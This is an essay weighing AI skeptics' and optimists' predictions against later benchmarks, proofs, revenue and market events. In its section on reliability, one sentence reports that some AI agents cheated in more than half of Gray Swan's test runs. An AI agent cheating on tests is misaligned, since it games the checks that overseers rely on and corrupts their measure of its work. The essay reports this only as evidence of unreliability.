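Forecasts for AI have also been too high. The survey's participants expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's main problem, about three times the actual share. Some predicted that job losses and safety concerns would attract much more attention. One would expect this kind of error from people who overrate what high scores mean in practice, although public opinion depends on much besides what AI can do.

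Leaders of AI companies have made bolder claims. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. That did not happen, and in January 2026 Cotra still gave only a 5% chance that AI would beat the best human experts in every field by the end of that year.

Self-driving cars have spread slowly, providing only 0.27% of US rideshare trips in late 2024. LEAP's median expert expected them to provide 20% by the end of 2030, and its median superforecaster expected 8%. A superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compared AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expected self-driving cars to take over nearly all trips eventually, but thought companies would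 have to deal with new regulations in one city after another. If he is right, a late milestone may be due more to regulation than to the cars' driving ability.

### Are proofs a favorable case?

The biggest surprises came in mathematics, where a computer can check the work. As with code, this makes it easier to train models. It also makes brute effort worthwhile, because ten thousand agents can pursue thousands of bad ideas as long as software can identify the one that works. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof he received from Alpöge the most horrendous he had ever read, but Lean could still verify their result on the Euler equations. A business plan of 17 million lines would be useless, however good, because nobody could check it.

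Cotra's forecasts for 2026 allow a rough comparison with other kinds of work. In January she chose two milestones in each of five areas, an easier one she thought had about an 80% chance of being reached by the end of the year and a harder one she gave about 20%. She assessed them as of mid-August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Easier milestone | Harder milestone | Can software check success? |
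|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Hardest Olympiad problem: done | Publishable paper: mathematics done, writing doubtful | Mostly |
| Playing games | Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | A complex new game as well as a top player: not yet | Yes |
| Designing games | Simple two-hour game: probably done | Excellent ten-hour game: not yet | No |
| Video | Coherent four-minute story: close | Festival-quality short film: not yet | No |
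| Logistics | Child's birthday party: unclear | Wedding for 100 guests: far off | No |

Mathematics was well ahead of Cotra's forecasts. Playing and designing games were a little ahead, and video and logistics were about on schedule. This supports the objection that proofs are a favorable case, but since none of the five areas was clearly behind, it doesn't support the idea that progress elsewhere was an illusion. Overall, Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She acknowledged that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

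A model can't satisfy a sound proof checker without a valid proof, so the ease of checking proofs doesn't make the test flawed. But success on proofs may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. A model that can prove a famous theorem may still be unable to run a wedding, where no program can check whether a caterer is reliable or a seating plan will offend a guest.

Revenue is the main exception, because customers decide for themselves what a product is worth. But the figures for the three companies don't show what people bought. If much of it was computer code, automatic tests could have helped confirm that it worked.

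## What did skeptics claim, and how did their claims fare?

Several well-known skeptics had expected AI to stall, and the revenue figures and the 2026 proofs went against that prediction. But skeptics made three kinds of claim. Some argued that a particular score overstated a model's ability. Others argued that models of a certain type couldn't do certain things, such as reason about everyday events. Others expected AI to stay unreliable or make little money. A skeptic can be right about one of these and wrong about the rest. If a model has memorized exam answers, its score is inflated, but a later model may still learn the subject, and a company may sell either model at a profit.

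### Claims that scores overstated ability

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warned in their newsletter that its exam results might reflect memorized answers. They cited a test on the programming-contest site Codeforces, in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten easy problems from before its training cutoff and none of ten newer ones. They added that even without memorization, a bar exam score would be a poor measure of ability to do legal work, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

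Both points have held up. Spiesberger and colleagues later found close duplicates of most Codeforces problems in another model's training data. But although the leak explains one model's results on old problems, it doesn't explain the progress that followed. By 2025 AI systems were performing at gold-medal level in a major programming contest with new problems.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warned in 2021 against "wishful mnemonics", names like "reading comprehension" that lead people to assume a high-scoring model understands what it reads. She and her colleagues later tested models on ARC-style grid puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside" and "above". In 2023 GPT-4 solved 33% of them and people solved 91%. Two years later her group found that OpenAI's o3 could match people's accuracy when it read the puzzles as text, but its explanations relied on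 superficial features of the grids more often than people's did.

That result supports Mitchell's view that accuracy can overstate how well a model understands an idea. It also shows that the gap in accuracy, which had looked enormous, closed within two years. Mitchell's claims were mostly about what scores mean, so later high scores don't refute them.

In March 2022, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", an article by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued that models were getting better at predicting words, which is not the same as comprehension, and that common benchmarks were poor at distinguishing the two. Three months later, Minerva set its record on MATH, and checks for memorization found little evidence of it. Marcus was right that benchmarks had flaws, but those flaws explained only a small part of the later gains.

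### Claims that models couldn't do something

A wrong answer shows what one model did on one occasion. To conclude that no model of the same type will ever succeed, a skeptic also needs a reason why a larger model or better training wouldn't help.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller offered such a reason in their 2020 paper "Climbing towards NLU". They defined meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and argued that a system trained only on text has no way to learn it. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and impersonates one of the two. It manages small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help because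 it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the same message, and its replies were useless.

Bender and Koller's argument has failed as a prediction about what models could do. Models now solve new problems and write working programs, which takes more than a plausible reply. The argument's claim about meaning is harder to judge, because under Bender and Koller's definition useful advice doesn't prove understanding, so no test score could refute it. They also allowed that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other data. Developers now train models on images and on the results of running code, so these models aren't a clean test of the original claim.

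Marcus relied more on examples. In January 2020 he gave GPT-2 a story in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 put the number of frogs at seventeen. That August he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tried GPT-3 on a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." They had first tried their questions on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3 and dropped the ones it answered sensibly, so their list shows that the weaknesses existed but not how common they were.

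The blogger Scott Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes. The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, an index of his blog, quotes him in *Gary Marcus* as saying that he put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old. She got 73% right, and GPT-3 got 63%. Nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she was missing part of her brain, he argued, so GPT-3's mistakes didn't prove that it lacked some essential ability. Alexander also observed that most of the flaws on Marcus's lists soon disappeared in later versions of GPT. According to *Open Thread 228*, Marcus objected to the suggestion that he thought GPT's performance "proves" something about the whole approach. If he meant the failures only as evidence, the later successes weaken his case without refuting it.

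### Did scaling hit a wall?

Marcus's 2022 article also argued that scaling laws, the regular improvements from larger models and more data, were only observations and might stop holding. Many researchers disagreed. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, recalls that two months after his article Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, declared "The Game is Over!" and said the remaining work was mainly to make models bigger and more efficient. By late 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was also saying that scaling laws were not physical laws.

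Marcus was right that size alone would not be enough. Even Minerva had depended on new methods, and in 2024 developers turned to models trained to reason at length. Progress continued, however. In the same 2025 article, Marcus doubted that reasoning would rescue the industry, since companies were demonstrating it mainly in mathematics and coding, where they could generate large amounts of verified data. Those two areas did advance especially fast, but the best success rate on freelance projects, which human judges assess, also rose steeply within about a year.

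Some of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as the same type of system. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* points out that reasoning models can double-check their work but are still language models with extra training. Marcus favors "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with classical methods such as logic and explicit rules. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem were language models, but their final proof was checked in Lean, which is classical software. Because the 2022 article didn't specify which systems would count, Marcus's supporters can credit the proof to hybrids and his critics to language models with tools.

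### Chollet's changing position

In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, François Chollet said language models relied largely on memorized patterns. After o3's results on his puzzles that December, he accepted that something new had happened. By January 2026, he and his colleagues had written that reasoning systems had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

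They also argued that such systems could reliably automate a task only if the training data covered the necessary knowledge and something could check the result. They argued that human reasoning doesn't depend on prior knowledge in the same way. Mathematics meets both conditions, so the 2026 proofs fit this rule. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games fit it less well, though the games also give clear feedback.

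Chollet and colleagues also made the bolder claim that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were still science fiction. The Navier–Stokes proof makes this claim look weaker than it did in January, because the agents finished an argument that experts had been unable to complete. It doesn't clearly refute the claim, since the agents extended a strategy that human mathematicians had published.

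### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a team at Apple, including some of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic, published "The Illusion of Thinking", which tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain point the accuracy of both fell to zero. The reasoning models also wrote less as they approached that point, and giving them the method for solving the puzzle hardly helped. Many readers took this as proof that the models couldn't really reason.

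However, scores can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. The shortest solution with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the team counted a solution only if every move was legal and it solved the puzzle, so even rare mistakes add up. If its mistakes are independent, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right solves seven disks (127 moves) 88% of the time, ten disks (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and twelve disks (4,095 moves) only 2% of the time. Compounding mistakes don't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, but they do mean that the scores alone can't show where reasoning broke down.

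Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, with Claude as his co-author. They argued that the models had run into limits on the length of their answers, and that they did well when asked to write a program that would print the moves. They also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, yet the Apple team had marked models wrong for not finding one. Lawsen later said that he had meant the reply partly as a joke and that it contained errors.

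A more careful replication, "Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking", partly supported both Apple and its critics. Once the researchers removed the impossible river crossings, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi they still struggled at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages, so answer length wasn't the whole problem. Apple had found a real weakness in carrying out long procedures by hand. But Apple's study had no human comparison, and most people would also make a mistake somewhere in writing out the 1,023 moves for ten disks. The study was weak evidence that reasoning models couldn't reason, and a year later such models were producing long proofs that a computer could check.

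### A bet with a deadline

Marcus has also made claims that judges can settle. In December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing Pulitzer-caliber books, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. At the end of 2025, Marcus judged that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none had solved any.

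A year later, at least two of the tasks look much closer to being done. GPT-6 Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean in 17 hours, and AI systems have learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people need. Neither result completes its task, because the bet covers translating arbitrary proofs and learning almost any game. The literary tasks look furthest off, and judges may disagree about what counts as Pulitzer-caliber. So Marcus could still win the bet even if AI does several things he considered unlikely.

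### Claims that AI would stay unreliable or lose money

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus predicted that chatbots would keep making things up and that agents would be "far from reliable", except perhaps in very narrow uses. Both predictions held. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. Models and agents were still unreliable in late 2026. The leading models failed some easy questions when asked repeatedly, and some agents cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's test runs.

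But "unreliable" doesn't refer to a specific error rate. If a model's error rate fell from 20% to 1%, a prediction that it would keep making errors would still be correct, even though the model had become far more useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more measured claim in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expected AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organizations are slow to change how they work even when models improve quickly. Models did better on tests than on freelance work in 2025, which fits this view. Revenue that grew nearly fivefold in a year fits it less well, but customers can buy a tool long before it transforms their business. The forecast covers decades, so it is too early to judge.

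Marcus's financial predictions have a longer record. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) recalls warning in August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. He expected companies to use such similar methods that none could keep a technical lead, which would cause price wars and leave little profit. In his view, prices have since fallen, competition has increased and profits are still elusive. He grants that reliability is arguably improving, but doubts that it will improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars invested.

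But Marcus admitted at the end of 2024 that he had been "flat out wrong" about investors. He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, and it then raised money at a valuation above $150 billion. A year later he predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, though he allowed that valuations might rise before they fell.

Events in November 2026 supported both sides. In *Game over, man*, Marcus (2026) wrote on November 16 that the bubble seemed to have burst. Shares in Oracle, a major supplier of computing power to OpenAI, had fallen about 61% since he called the peak in September 2025. He also questioned whether Anthropic's share sale that Thursday would succeed. The sale succeeded and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). By the end of the first day of trading, the company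 was worth $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026).

AI stocks then kept falling. Bomey (2026) reports in *The economy is hot, but stocks are not* that by November 25 the chipmaker Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion in value since its October peak. Nearly half of that loss followed a scandal in which Nvidia removed and then reinstated its chief executive, which has little to do with whether AI works. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) also thinks a bubble is bursting, but he is less confident than he was about the housing bubble 20 years ago because AI is such a new technology.

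Even a market crash would be weak evidence about AI's abilities, because investors can overpay for a useful technology, especially if, as Marcus expects, competition passes most of the benefit on to customers.

### When a model later passes a failed question

When a new model correctly answers one of the skeptics' old trick questions, they can reasonably reply that developers may have trained on it, deliberately or not, because these questions circulate widely online. A model that now says there are seven frogs on the log may only have learned that answer.

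BERT's uneven results after extra training on HANS-like examples show that a problem can seem solved to someone who tests only familiar types of sentence.

Testing a model on new questions can show whether it has learned a skill or improved because it trained on the skeptic's published examples. Say a model now answers 19 of 20 published questions correctly. If it also gets 94 of 100 new ones right, it has learned the skill. If it gets only 50 right, training on the published examples probably explains much of the improvement. Another check is to test a model whose training data ended before the skeptic published the examples.

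The skeptics' reply holds for some weaker models, but it doesn't explain in general why old failures disappeared, because the strongest models' scores dropped little or not at all on the retests of GSM8K and MATH.

### Keeping score

Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. In nine of the 17, he predicted that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, reasoning mistakes or light regulation in the United States. Predictions like these are usually right, whoever makes them. One reader of Marcus's newsletter rewrote several of his predictions as an optimist might. The reader changed "No single system will solve more than 4" of the bet's tasks to say that a single system could solve "Up to 4" in 2025. The same outcome would make both versions look right, although they give opposite impressions.

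Comparing a forecaster with other people is more informative. One common measure is the squared error (p − x)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If Marcus and everyone else gave a 95% chance that chatbots would still make things up, they would all get the same score. But in January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 that year. OpenAI didn't, so the market's squared error was 0.58, while someone who had given a 20% chance would have had an error of 0.04. Marcus deserves credit for doubting that GPT-5 would come in 2024, though he gave no probability and also allowed for the possibility that GPT-5 would come out and disappoint.

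That doubt was one of seven predictions for 2024. Marcus considered all seven "pretty much right on the money", except possibly for o3. He then asked a critic to review the list. The critic compared each prediction with its opposite, judged which looked more accurate, and scored the list 3.25 out of 7.

| Prediction for 2024 | Critic's score | Reason or point in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | There were more than 20 |
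| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Whether reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Little dispute |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage) for anyone | 0.8 | The leading companies stayed the same |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | None |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Whether trying AI counts as adopting it |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Whether Nvidia's profits count |

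Marcus called the review uncharitable. He said there were only about two such models when he predicted 7 to 10, and that corporate trials aren't adoption. The critic conceded that a total of 4, or at a stretch 5, would also be defensible. They mostly disagree about what the predictions meant, not what happened in 2024. A more specific prediction, such as "fewer than 20% of large firms will use AI every day in December", would have left much less room for disagreement.

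A far larger count has the same difficulty. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by the GitHub user davegoldblatt, scored 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter against the evidence as of March 2026. Marcus did well on the claims that could be checked, and best on the specific, technical ones. But language models made all the judgments, and nobody verified them. In a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, which the site frontpage reproduces, the dataset's creator conceded that using a language model to judge claims about language models was a real weakness.

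The total also depends on how often Marcus repeated himself. Suppose a writer says 90 times, correctly, that chatbots make things up, and 10 times, wrongly, that progress has stopped. The writer is right about 90% of the claims but only half of the topics. A commenter in the frontpage discussion suggested giving less credit for a true claim when the writer uses it to support a false one, for example by correctly describing a model's mistakes and then wrongly concluding that the technology has no future.

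Another widely cited skeptic, Ed Zitron, fared much worse. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checked predictions from Zitron's talks and newsletter. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta a dying company and said that firms such as Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. The next year revenue rose 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft. Zitron also said that someone at Google should lose his job for forecasting 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot, which later reached 750 million.

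Luu's sample wasn't random, since ChatGPT suggested the predictions and Luu then read the posts. But Luu left out claims that could hardly fail. For example, Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, and an online critic had counted this as a failed prediction of collapse. OpenAI raised the money, so the prediction was technically right, but Luu thought it too empty to count either way.

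### What the optimists missed

Some optimists were at least as wrong as the skeptics. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years, or perhaps ten. Marcus predicted that AI would replace few if any radiologists in 2025. He also rejected Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, and expected driverless cars to stay limited to a modest number of cities.

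In each case the optimists were too quick to predict real-world effects from what a system could do. Reading a scan, for example, is only part of a radiologist's job. The skeptics' emphasis on reliability was useful because a system that is usually right may still need a person to check every result.

These skeptics wrongly expected the weaknesses of one year's models to last. A client who followed Marcus's advice about agents in January 2025 would have avoided a lot of unusable work that year. By November 2026, that client would have been turning down agents that could complete about two in five of the index's projects.
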